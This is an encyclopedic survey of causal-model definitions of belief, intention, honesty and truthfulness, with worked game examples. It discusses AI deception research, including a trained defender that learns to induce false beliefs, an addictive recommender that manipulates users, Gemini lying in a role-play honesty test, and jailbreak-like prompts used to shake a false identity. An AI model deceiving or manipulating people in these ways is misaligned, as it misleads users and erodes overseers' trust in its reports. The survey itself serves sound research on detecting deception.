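# Formal definitions of belief, intention and planning in causal models

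## Causal models with decisions, utilities and several agents

A causal model describes mathematically how the parts of a situation depend on one another. It consists of variables and, for each variable, an equation that gives its value from the values of its direct causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed such models to work out what happens when somebody changes a system from outside. Researchers have since added variables for an agent's decisions and goals, and used the enlarged models to define what it means for a human or artificial agent to believe something, intend an outcome or plan.

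People already say that AI systems deceive, manipulate and intend things, but there is no agreed test of whether such statements are true. Researchers often avoid these words. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give some examples in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. One group studying manipulation wrote that a system acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive", and another, working on lie detection in language models, left the intention to deceive out of its definition of lying because intention had no clear definition for such models. An honest speaker says what it believes, so a test of honesty needs an account of belief. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, point out that no theory of belief is universally accepted and that ascribing beliefs to machines is controversial. Judgements of moral responsibility need an account of intention,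 so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) set out to supply one in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*.

### Variables, equations and interventions

The trolley problem can be written as a simple causal model. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Following Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, let A be 1 if the bystander pulls the lever and 0 otherwise, let O₁ be 1 if the five die, and let O₂ be 1 if the one person dies. The equations are O₁ = 1 − A and O₂ = A. Whatever determines A lies outside the story, so the modeller represents it with an exogenous variable, a background factor that has no equation of its own.

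A setting assigns a value to every background factor. If no variable causes itself, directly or through other variables, a setting determines the values of all the other variables. These can be computed in order, starting with the variables that depend only on background factors, then the variables that depend on those, and so on. The equations are deterministic, so the only randomness is in the probability distribution over settings. The probability of an event is the total probability of the settings in which it happens.

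An intervention replaces a variable's equation from outside. A hard intervention replaces it with a constant. If somebody forces the lever, for example, A = 1 whatever the bystander was going to do. A soft intervention replaces it with a different equation. If a saboteur wires the lever backwards, the equations for the outcomes become O₁ = A and O₂ = 1 − A. Either way, the other equations stay the same, so the effects only run downstream. For example, dragging the man off the side track sets O₂ to 0 but does not affect the lever.

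### Decisions, utilities and policies

A causal influence model adds two kinds of variable to a causal model. A decision variable has no equation until an agent supplies one. A utility variable takes real values, and the agent prefers larger ones. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gave the model its present form, building on a 2002 proposal by the statistician Philip Dawid. The model is also called a "structural causal influence model" or "causal influence diagram".

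The arrows of the diagram need two readings. An arrow into an ordinary variable or a utility stands for causal dependence. An arrow into a decision is an information link, and it shows what the agent can observe when it decides. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's decision for every observation it may make. Put a policy in the place of the missing equation and the result is an ordinary causal model, in which each setting again determines the value of every variable. (An agent that wants to randomise gets a private random number as one more observation.) The expected utility of a policy π is then an average over settings,

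E_π[U] = Σ P(e) · U_π(e),

where the sum runs over all settings e, and U_π(e) is the utility that results in setting e when the agent follows π. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

Ward and colleagues use a content recommender as their running example, adapted from earlier work by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It has four variables:

- X, the user's preference, is comedy or drama. A background factor settles it, with probability 0.5 for each.
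- D, the recommender's decision, is to show comedy, drama or addictive content. An information link runs from X to D, because the recommender has inferred the preference from past behaviour.
- H is whether the user watches. The user watches if D matches X or if D is addictive, and otherwise does not.
- U, the recommender's utility, is 1 if the user watches and 0 if not.

There are only two settings, so the expected utilities are quick to work out.

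| Policy | Utility if the user prefers comedy | Utility if the user prefers drama | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching: show what the user prefers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Addictive: always show addictive content | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always comedy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With two possible observations and three kinds of content, there are nine deterministic policies. Ward and colleagues describe two optimal ones, the matching policy and the addictive policy, but under the equations two hybrids also score 1. One of these shows comedy to comedy lovers and addictive content to everybody else. Expected utility therefore does not distinguish a helpful recommender from a manipulative one here. Without the information link, the recommender cannot match content to users, and only the addictive policy still scores 1.

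The same example shows why the definitions need equations and not only statistics. Pearl sorted questions about a system into a hierarchy of prediction, intervention and counterfactual. Suppose the recommender follows the matching policy. An observer who sees comedy on the screen can infer that the user loves comedy, and so predicts with probability 1 that the user will watch. If the observer instead forces the screen to show comedy, the choice gives no information about the user's preference, and the probability of watching is 0.5. For a counterfactual, suppose the recommender always shows comedy and the user did not watch. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard procedure for working out whether this user would have watched a drama, which is to use the evidence to update the probabilities of the settings, make the intervention, and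 recompute. Since the user did not watch comedy, the setting must be the one where the user prefers drama, so the user would have watched a drama.

Some papers, including Friedl and colleagues' and Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), give each variable a probability distribution conditional on its direct causes instead of an equation. Such models suffice for prediction and intervention, but not in general for counterfactuals, so a definition of intention that compares, setting by setting, what would follow from two policies needs the equations. Even the models without equations make the substantial assumption that their arrows are causal. Hammond and colleagues note that in the older influence diagrams of decision analysis, a path between two non-decision variables need not represent a causal relationship. Anyone who reads such a diagram causally is adding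 a claim about the world and has to defend it.

A model with a single decision can also describe an agent that acts many times, if the decision is the choice of its whole policy and the utility is the accumulated reward. Ward and colleagues therefore consider only single decisions. They represent a chat with a language model in the same way as the recommender, with the prompt as the system's observation, its message as the decision, and the human's reply as the outcome that affects utility.

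### Policy oracles and robust optimality

An observer can learn rather little about an agent from a single policy. A thermostat wired to one rule and a resident who wants a warm room may do the same things all winter. Zachary Kenton and colleagues have proposed that agents differ from other systems in that they would adapt their policy if the relevant parts of their environment changed. The causal definitions represent this adaptation with a policy oracle, which maps each intervention on the environment to the policy that the agent would then adopt. The oracle is robustly optimal if, under every intervention, the policy it returns maximises expected utility. Friedl and colleagues use the same definition and call an agent with such an oracle "robustly capable".

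Ward and colleagues describe an intervention that makes the user immune to temptation, so that H = watch only when D matches X. The addictive policy now scores 0 and only the matching policy scores 1, so a robustly optimal recommender's oracle must return the matching policy. A recommender that keeps showing addictive content to everybody is therefore optimal in the original model but not robustly optimal. A different intervention makes the user watch whatever is shown. All nine policies then score 1, and robust optimality does not determine which one the oracle returns. Such ties make it harder to infer an agent's reasons from changes in its behaviour, because an indifferent agent may change or keep its policy for no reason.

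The oracle takes the intervention as input. This assumes that the agent learns of the change before it chooses a policy. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI weather reporter that answers questions using a station's measurements. The station's wind gauge jams and then always shows "no wind". If a robustly capable reporter learns of this, and its utility depends on the real weather rather than the reading, it stops repeating the gauge's reading and instead uses the other measurements or how windy the place usually is.

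No real system is optimal under every possible intervention, so the definition describes an ideal. Richens and Everitt weaken it by allowing the agent some regret, meaning a shortfall in expected utility compared with the best policy available under the same intervention. They also consider only local interventions, which transform a variable's value without reference to the other variables (moving an object, or flipping a yes to a no), and random mixtures of these. How close present AI systems come even to the weakened ideal is an empirical question, and Ward and colleagues concede that the answer is unclear for language models.

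### Several agents

A causal game is a causal influence model with more than one agent, each with its own decisions and utilities. Each agent's expected utility depends on every agent's policy, so an agent's best policy can be defined only relative to the policies of the others. A policy is a best response if no alternative would give the agent a higher expected utility, given the other agents' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a list of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the rest.

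Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, knows which, and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees only whether the worker went to university and decides whether to offer a job. The job adds 5 to the worker's utility, and going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from turning a hard worker away.

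Suppose that no worker goes to university, and that the firm hires those without a degree and rejects those with one. The worker gets 5 and could only lose by studying. The firm learns nothing from the missing degree, so it expects 0.5 · 3 − 0.5 · 2 = 0.5 from hiring and −0.5 from rejecting, and it hires. Rejecting graduates is an odd policy, but the firm loses nothing by it because no graduate ever applies. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. In another equilibrium, everybody goes to university and the firm hires only graduates. The worker's expected utility is then 3.5, the value of the job minus the average cost of university, 1.5. In a third, the hard-working type tosses a coin. A causal question about a game can therefore have several correct answers, one for each equilibrium, and Hammond and colleagues define the answer as the whole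 set.

Games also show more clearly than single-agent models that it matters whether an intervention comes before or after the agents settle on their policies. If it comes before, they know of it and can respond. Suppose that in the equilibrium where nobody studies, a lottery sends half of all workers to university. If the firm has already fixed its policy, half the workers pay for a degree and lose the job because of it, and the worker's expected utility falls to 0.5 · 5 + 0.5 · (−1.5) = 1.75. If the firm hears of the lottery first, it realises that a degree now carries no information about the worker and hires everybody, so the worker's expected utility is 4.25. A policy oracle records how agents respond when they know of the intervention.

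All this assumes that the agents share one correct model of the game and know that they share it. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) call such a model "common knowledge". The assumption is a poor one when one party is deceiving or testing the other, and their paper, *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, drops it. (A MAID is a multi-agent influence diagram, the form of diagram on which causal games build.)

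### Two readings of one diagram

A diagram does not show whose view of the world it represents. It can be read as an objective model, which represents the world as it is, or as a subjective model, which represents the world as the agent believes it to be. In a subjective model, an optimal policy is one that is best in the agent's own view. The equations look the same under both readings, but the conclusions can be very different.

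In the recommender example, suppose that addictive content always works in the recommender's subjective model, but the actual user is the one who cannot be tempted. The addictive policy then has an expected utility of 1 in the subjective model and 0 in the objective one. An observer who knew only the objective model would call the recommender incompetent, even though it made a good choice given its false model.

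Friedl and colleagues explicitly separate the objective model from the subjective one, using the example of a football referee. The linesmen always report correctly whether a player is offside, but the referee believes that someone has bribed them, so his subjective model has no arrow from the player's position to the report. When the linesmen correctly report that a goal was onside, he discounts the report and rules it offside. His call is honest, because honesty depends on his subjective model and he said what he believed. It is still false, because truthfulness depends only on the objective model.

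Philosophers writing about intention have long discussed the case of Louis, which Ward and colleagues retell. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, yet hardly anyone would say that he intended to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian. In Louis's subjective model, the pedestrian and the uncle are two different people. This is why the standard way to assess intention is to use the agent's subjective model.

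Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model and the objective model contain the same variables, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. The second assumption is mild, but the first excludes many cases, arguably including that of Louis. If his model has one variable for the uncle's fate and another for the pedestrian's, while the objective model has a single variable for both, then the case falls outside their framework. They acknowledge that an advanced AI system might divide the world into quite different variables than its developers do, and leave the problem open. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner relax a different restriction by allowing the agent to be unsure which equations hold. Their agent has an epistemic state, which consists of a utility function and a probability distribution over pairs of a causal model and a setting, but every model under consideration still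 has the same variables.

The utility variable also has two readings. It may represent the objective on which developers trained a system, or the goal the trained system actually pursues. For example, one recommender might aim to get the user to watch, and another only to match the user's taste. Matching the user's taste is optimal for both in the original environment, so if both do it, their behaviour there doesn't distinguish them. If the user instead watches only addictive content, the first recommender switches to that content while the second keeps matching the user's taste. Friedl and colleagues stress that training can leave such ambiguities unresolved, so that a system competently pursues a goal its developers did not choose.

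The subjective reading fits the ordinary concepts better, but an observer cannot simply look up a neural network's subjective model. An observer can work with the objective reading by intervening on the environment and watching what the agent does. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent with low regret across a large enough family of interventions must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment, and that an optimal agent must have learned an exact one. The subjective model of such an agent must therefore be close to the objective one.

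The theorem takes the agent's utility function as known, and it covers only tasks in which the decision does not affect the parts of the environment on which utility depends. The recommender does not meet this second condition, because its choice of content influences whether the user watches. Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension to such cases by Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025). Foxabbott and colleagues remark in a footnote that one can take the "ground truth" model to be the outside modeller's own beliefs about the situation. On that view, comparing the subjective and objective models means comparing the agent's beliefs with the modeller's, and a mismatch may be the modeller's mistake.

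### Three senses of intention

"Intention" is ambiguous, which affects what can be claimed for the definitions. Philosophers since Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) have distinguished acting intentionally, the intention with which someone acts, and intending to do something later. Suppose that Alice waters her plants. She waters them intentionally if she does it on purpose rather than by accidentally knocking over the can. The intention with which she waters them is to make them grow. If on Monday she intends to water them on Friday, she has an intention for the future, even though she has not yet acted on it.

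The causal definitions are meant to capture the intention with which an agent acts. Ward and colleagues say this explicitly and relate this intention to the agent's reasons for its choice. If Alice's plants were guaranteed to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so their growth was her reason for watering them. This sense of intention suits a causal influence model well because reasons are represented as a dependence of the choice on its expected effects, which a modeller can test by intervening on those effects.

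The formalism takes acting intentionally for granted. It treats whatever value the decision variable has as the agent's own choice, so it cannot represent a slip of the hand. It treats intentions for the future only partially, at best. Ward and colleagues argue that an agent which chooses a whole policy has committed its later decisions. This accounts for Alice having a rule for Friday, but not obviously for how she decides whether to stick to her plan or reconsider when Friday comes and she would rather stay in bed. Belief-desire-intention logics traditionally study this stronger kind of commitment, and they usually take intention as a primitive notion instead of defining it from beliefs and utilities.

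## Belief as acting as if a proposition were true

Causal games allow a definition of belief that refers only to what an agent does. Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt proposed this definition in 2023 in their work on deception. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies it to two small games.

What an agent believes is a proposition, meaning a statement about the values of variables, such as "X is 1 and Y is not 0". Take an agent in a particular setting, with everybody's policies fixed, and suppose that it could also observe whether a proposition φ is true. Let d be what the agent actually does, d⁺ what it would do if it observed that φ is true, and d⁻ what it would do if it observed that φ is false. The agent believes φ if

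d = d⁺ and d ≠ d⁻.

In words, the agent acts as though it had observed φ to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed φ to be false. The belief is true if φ is true in that setting, and false otherwise.

If d⁺ and d⁻ are the same, the agent does not respond to φ. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) notes that the agent's behaviour then does not reveal what it believes about φ. If the agent responds to φ and d equals d⁻, it believes that φ is false. If d matches neither, it believes neither φ nor its negation. For example, someone who would go to a shop if it were open and stay at home if it were closed may phone first if they don't know whether it is open. Starace and colleagues call this attitude "acceptance" to make clear that they are not making a claim about a mental state.

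An agent cannot believe both φ and its negation, because it would have to do d⁺ and d⁻ at once. It also cannot have a false belief about something it observes, because an agent that sees that φ is false does d⁻. This consistency follows from the definition, so it is not evidence that an agent reasons well. People arguably hold contradictory beliefs sometimes, and the definition cannot represent such beliefs.

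The definition assumes there is a fact about what the agent would do if it could also observe whether φ is true. Sahbane and colleagues therefore restrict it to agents in Kenton and colleagues' sense, which adapt their policies to such changes. For an ideal agent, a modeller can add an information link from φ to the decision and work out the optimal policy.

### A signalling game

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its type and either defends its position or retreats. The attacker sees only this action before deciding whether to attack. The attacker's utility is 1 if it attacks a weak defender or leaves a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The defender gets 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

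In one Nash equilibrium, the defender always defends and the attacker attacks only if the defender retreats. A strong defender gets 3 by defending and would get 0 by retreating. A weak defender gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating, because the attacker would attack. Since both types defend, the probability that the defender is strong remains 0.9 after the attacker sees a defence. Holding back then has an expected utility of 0.9 and attacking 0.1, so the attacker holds back.

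In the setting where the defender is weak, it defends anyway, and the attacker holds back. The attacker would also have held back if it had observed that the defender was strong, but it would have attacked if it had observed that the defender was weak. So it responds to the proposition "the defender is strong" and acts as though this were true. Since the proposition is false, the attacker has a false belief.

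| Defender's actual type | What the attacker does | If it observed "strong" | If it observed "weak" | Its belief that the defender is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | holds back | holds back | attacks | true |
| Weak | holds back | holds back | attacks | false |

The attacker knows the rules and the probabilities and makes the best choice given its information, so it has made no error of reasoning. Since the players of a causal game share a correct model of it, a false belief can only come from missing information. Agents whose subjective models are wrong can be mistaken in other ways.

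The attacker's false belief also depends on the defender's policy. If weak defenders retreated, the attacker would attack them and have a true belief in both settings. The defender's expected utility would then be 0.9 · 3 + 0.1 · 1 = 2.8, less than the 2.9 it gets by always defending. Sahbane and colleagues found that a defender trained without a safeguard learned to always defend. Their program checked for false beliefs by going through every setting, which is easy in a game this small but may be intractable in a larger one.

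### Hard cases

The weak defender observes its own type, so it surely knows that it is weak. But in equilibrium it defends whatever its type, so it does not respond to the proposition "I am weak" and, by the definition, does not believe it. An advocate of the definition can reasonably reply that the belief would show if an intervention prevented the attacker from ever attacking, since the defender would then defend when strong and retreat when weak. But this reply changes the definition, which considers the agent's behaviour only in the game as it stands.

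Different propositions may also call for the same action. Suppose the attacker would hold back if it learned that a storm was coming. Holding back doesn't show that it believes a storm is coming, because it would also hold back if it learned that the weather was fine. The second condition, d ≠ d⁻, therefore fails, and the definition correctly ascribes no belief about the storm. This condition does not help if two propositions are always true together. Suppose that strong defenders, and only they, have full granaries, and that the attacker knows this. It would hold back if it saw a full granary and attack if it saw an empty one, so by the definition it believes that the granary is full, even if it never considers granaries when deciding. To distinguish the two beliefs, a modeller would need another decision for which only the granary matters, such as whether to lay siege.

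The definition ignores degrees of confidence. The attacker holds back whenever it thinks the defender is more likely strong than weak, so it has the same belief at a confidence of 0.51 as at 0.99. When the stakes are higher, the definition can also ascribe a belief that the agent considers unlikely to be true. If a successful attack on a weak defender is worth r instead of 1 and the defender's policy stays fixed, attacking is worth 0.1r and holding back is still worth 0.9, so the attacker attacks if r is greater than 9. At r = 10 it attacks, but it would have held back if it had observed a strong defender. By the definition, it therefore believes that the defender is weak, although it considers this only 10% likely. The definition would likewise imply that a homeowner who buys fire insurance believes the house will burn down.

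Including more actions in the decision reduces the problem. Somebody certain of a fire would also move the furniture out, so if the decision includes what to do with the furniture, the homeowner no longer acts as though certain. Varying the stakes can also reveal how confident an agent is. The attacker switches at r = 9 because it considers strength nine times as likely as weakness, so an observer who finds the switching point can recover the confidence of 0.9. Decision theorists since Frank Ramsey in the 1920s have reconstructed degrees of belief from preferences in much this way.

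An agent that believes A and believes B need not believe "A and B". For example, suppose a driver has to cross two mountain passes to reach a market, and each is independently open with probability 0.9. If she stays at home, her utility is 0. If she takes timber, she gains 1 if both passes are open and loses 1 if she has to turn back. If she takes fish, she gains 2 if both are open and loses 20 otherwise, because the fish rots.

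| What the driver has observed | Probability that both are open | Expected utility of timber | Expected utility of fish | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.81 | 0.62 | −2.18 | timber |
| One particular pass is open | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.2 | timber |
| Both are open | 1 | 1 | 2 | fish |
| At least one is closed | 0 | −1 | −20 | stay at home |

The driver takes timber. She would still take timber if she saw that the first pass was open, and would stay at home if she saw that it was closed, so she believes that the first pass is open. By the same reasoning, she believes that the second is open. But if she saw that both were open, she would take fish, so she does not believe that both are open. Nor does she believe that at least one is closed, because if she saw that, she would stay at home.

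This is not absurd, since an author can believe every sentence in a book and still expect a mistake somewhere. Game theorists often avoid the problem by using a stricter definition of belief. In the logic of *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), to believe something is to give it probability 1, and if A and B both have probability 1, so does "A and B". But under this definition, hardly anybody believes anything of interest. The attacker, who gives probability 0.9 to the defender being strong, would not believe that the defender is strong.

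### Dispositions and inner representations

The behavioural definition resembles established philosophical theories that say having a belief means having certain dispositions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini survey these theories in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). Ruth Barcan Marcus holds that someone who believes something is, in suitable circumstances, "disposed to act as if" it were so. Robert Stalnaker holds that people believe P if they tend to act in ways that would get them what they want in a world where P and their other beliefs are true. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) accordingly classes Ward's approach with the dispositional theories.

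The philosophers mean dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances, while the causal definition compares three choices in one game. Stalnaker also explains belief and desire in terms of each other, whereas a causal game specifies the agent's utility from the start. Knowing the utility makes it much easier to infer a belief from an action, but an observer of a real system has to work out both the utility and the belief. Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional theory goes further and counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of belief, so a system without experiences could be at most a borderline believer.

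Representational theories hold that to believe P is to have an inner state that carries the content P and plays the right causal role. On Jerry Fodor's version, such states can be true or false, they have causal powers, and the generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems easily meet these conditions. Their example is a simulated town whose inhabitants each combine a language model with a file of memories in English. One inhabitant, whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the neighbours and asked what they would like to do there. The sentences in the file are true or false, and they cause the agent's behaviour. Because this argument depends on the file, it does not apply directly to a language model without one.

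Each approach can attribute a belief where the other does not. The weak defender may well have an inner state that represents its weakness, though its choice does not depend on it. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up every response in an enormous table. If the table were good enough, the machine would pass any behavioural test, but nothing in it would obviously represent what the responses are about.

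Having content is also not enough for belief, because hopes and suppositions have content too. *Are language models rational?* (2024) identifies truth as the special standard for beliefs, meaning that a false belief is defective because it is false. This helps explain why a homeowner who buys insurance doesn't thereby believe that the house will burn down, since nobody thinks the homeowner made a mistake if it never does.

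### Standards for belief representations in language models

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accept that belief does not in general require inner representations, but they argue for looking inside language models. An experimenter can test people's beliefs by offering them bets, but a language model cannot receive the winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number in the network. One tool is a probe, a separate program that predicts from the network's internal activity whether the model takes a sentence to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether what a probe finds is like a belief, each of which can be met to varying degrees.

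*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer, because beliefs can explain why a model performs well only if many of them are true. But a probe can pass this test by detecting something other than truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

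*Coherence* requires beliefs to be roughly consistent, to stay the same when a proposition is rephrased, and to extend to logical combinations. A method that measures belief in "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work for their conjunction. A model can be coherent without believing every conjunction of things it believes, because degrees of belief are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. The driver's degrees of belief, 0.9 for each pass and 0.81 for both, obey them. Coherence alone is too weak, because other properties, such as being true in some imaginary world, have the same logical structure as truth.

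*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without it, researchers could not use a probe on questions whose answers they don't know. Herrmann and Levinstein include this standard for practical reasons and concede that a model might track the truth in different ways for different subjects. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had found some early evidence of this, as truth seemed to lie in different directions in a network's activity for plain and negated statements about cities.

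*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to somebody who wants to stay dry. Researchers could shift its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and see whether it now recommends a newspaper instead. This standard is the closest to the behavioural definition, since both compare what an agent does when a proposition is presented as true and as false, but here researchers intervene on an inner state instead of on what the agent observes. The standard is also the hardest to test in general, because the effect of a belief on the output depends on what the model is trying to do. For example, having more true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but in different ways.

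### Context and role-play

A simple behavioural test of what a language model believes is to ask it. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a criterion of this kind from Schwitzgebel: a model believes P if, when asked directly, it consistently says P or something that fits with P. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why such evidence can mislead. We usually infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we have a good idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. It is much less clear what, if anything, a language model wants. In a conversation, its only actions are utterances, so if it contradicts itself, we have no other behaviour to show which statement it believes. Models that write software or operate other programs offer more evidence, since what they do can conflict with what they say.

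Role-play is a particular difficulty. In one honesty test, the instructions tell the model that it is a secret service agent guarding documents, and the President asks whether they are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said they were, but it wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, describing its own ramrod posture and professional calm. An actor who says false things on stage neither believes them nor tries to make the audience believe them. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such instructions were likely to come up in real use, the larger and newer models called most of them implausible.

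In other cases, the instructions seem to change what the model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. When they later said it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself, it still claimed to be Qwen. It gave up the claim only after long questioning with convincing evidence or under prompts that resembled jailbreak attempts. When the instructions instead said "Pretend you are Qwen" or gave it a role from the honesty test, the same request almost always led it to identify itself as Gemini. This difference suggests that a plausible false instruction can give the model a false belief, whereas the model treats an obvious fiction as role-play.

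The behavioural definition can accommodate this because it assigns beliefs in a setting, which includes the instructions. A model that gives different answers under different instructions may have different beliefs in each case. But this makes it harder to catch a model lying. Researchers often use a neutral conversation to establish what a model believes, then call it dishonest if it says the opposite elsewhere. That inference fails if the model's belief changed between the two settings.

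### Ascribing beliefs because they predict behaviour

Smith and colleagues nevertheless defend talk of beliefs on practical grounds. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts what it does. If a programmer sees that a model believes the project uses one tool when it uses another, the programmer knows what to add to the instructions. On this view, there may be no fact about a belief's exact content. If someone says they left their keycard at home, it may be indeterminate whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. The attacker's belief about the granary may be indeterminate in the same way.

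One objection is that judging belief by whether it is useful to attribute it makes belief a matter of the observer's convenience. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, replies that usefulness is evidence of belief, not its definition. We accept that gravity is real because it explains how things move, and we can accept that an agent's beliefs are real for a similar reason. He also thinks inconsistent answers do not prove that language models lack beliefs, since a network trained only to predict text may form belief-like states because they help with prediction.

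Experiments can test how well beliefs predict behavior. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for three probability estimates and 13 decisions. Some of the decisions were bets or had stated penalties for mistakes, and they varied the stakes much as r varies in the war game. They then fitted a statistical model in which all the responses to a case depend on a single degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a higher degree of belief always makes one of the two actions more likely.

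For the most capable models, the number inferred from some responses predicted the others well. These predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, and weaker models did much worse. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from all the other responses. Weaker models often needed more certainty before acting when the same choice was presented as a bet, but the strongest models mostly did not. The strongest model mostly acted on bets as its degree of belief and the stated odds required, even though the bets were hypothetical. Herrmann and Levinstein had thought bets ineffective for language models because there is no real payment.

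Smolin and Wilder also measured how much beliefs vary between conversations. They had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Some beliefs therefore belong more to a model in a particular conversation than to the model in general, though evidence from one line of reasoning usually still helped predict responses after another.

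These results support a graded version of the behavioural definition, at least for single decisions about yes-or-no questions. They provide weaker support for ascribing beliefs to a model that may be lying, because the tasks gave the models no reason to hide their beliefs. Smith and colleagues note that consistent answers to rephrased questions are often enough to establish a belief, but may not be if the model is lying consistently. An observer then has to infer the belief from the model's behaviour in other contexts, where its beliefs may differ.

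## Belief as an internal model of the world

The behavioural definition assigns beliefs one proposition at a time, by comparing what an agent does with what it would do if it knew more. A second account represents all of the agent's beliefs together as a subjective model, which is a causal model with its own arrows and probabilities. Given what the agent observes, this model yields a probability for every variable. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define a belief as any probability statement that follows from such a model, for example that a treatment will work with probability 0.8. They intend the model as a mathematical description that fits the agent's behaviour, and make no claim about how the agent works inside.

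This account avoids several problems of the behavioural definition. The weak defender in the signalling game believes it is weak, whether or not this affects its choice. The attacker's confidence of 0.9 is part of its belief, and someone can buy fire insurance without believing the house will burn down. But an observer has to justify ascribing a whole model to the agent, including probabilities the agent may never act on.

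### Truthful and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues use subjective models to separate honesty from truthfulness. Suppose somebody asks an agent for the value of a variable Y, and it answers y. The answer is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if y is the agent's best guess, meaning that

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | observations) for every possible value y′,

where Pr_A is the probability in the agent's subjective model. A policy is truthful or honest if all its answers are.

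Take the AI weather reporter again, with some invented numbers. It has to say whether the sun shone, but it sees only a rain gauge that reads "dry" or "wet". The sun shines on 60% of days. The gauge reads "dry" on 90% of sunny days and on half of the other days. After a dry reading, the probability of sunshine is therefore

0.6 · 0.9 / (0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.5) = 0.54 / 0.74 ≈ 0.73.

A second reporter knows how the gauge works but wrongly believes that the sun shines on only 30% of days. After a dry reading, it gives sunshine a probability of 0.27 / 0.62 ≈ 0.44.

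| Reporter | Reading | Its probability of sunshine | Honest answer | How often this answer is false, given the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | dry | 0.73 | sunny | 27% |
| Accurate | wet | 0.23 | not sunny | 23% |
| Gloomy | dry | 0.44 | not sunny | 73% |
| Gloomy | wet | 0.08 | not sunny | 23% |

On a dry but overcast day, the accurate reporter makes an honest but false report, and nobody with only this gauge could do better. On a dry and sunny day, the gloomy reporter also makes an honest but false report, this time because its model is wrong. If the gloomy reporter said "sunny" to please its audience, its report would be true but dishonest.

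Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that a question about Y could instead ask how confident the agent is, which would require a different definition of honesty. They chose best guesses partly because language models mostly make plain assertions. As a result, a reporter that is 51% sure of sunshine counts as honest if it simply says that the sun shone. Many people would think "I'm not sure" more honest, but the formalism does not include that answer. Honest answers can also be jointly inconsistent, like the driver's beliefs about her mountain passes. If there were seven such passes instead of two, the honest answer about each would be that it is open. But the probability that all seven are open would be about 0.48, so the honest answer to "Are they all open?" would be no.

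### Beliefs derived from preferences

Decision theorists use representation theorems to justify ascribing probabilities to an agent. In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's preferences among all possible actions obey certain axioms of rationality, that person acts as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. In 2024, Joseph Halpern and Evan Piermont proved a similar result for causal models. If an agent's preferences among interventions obey their axioms, the agent acts as if it had a causal model, with equations, probabilities and a utility function.

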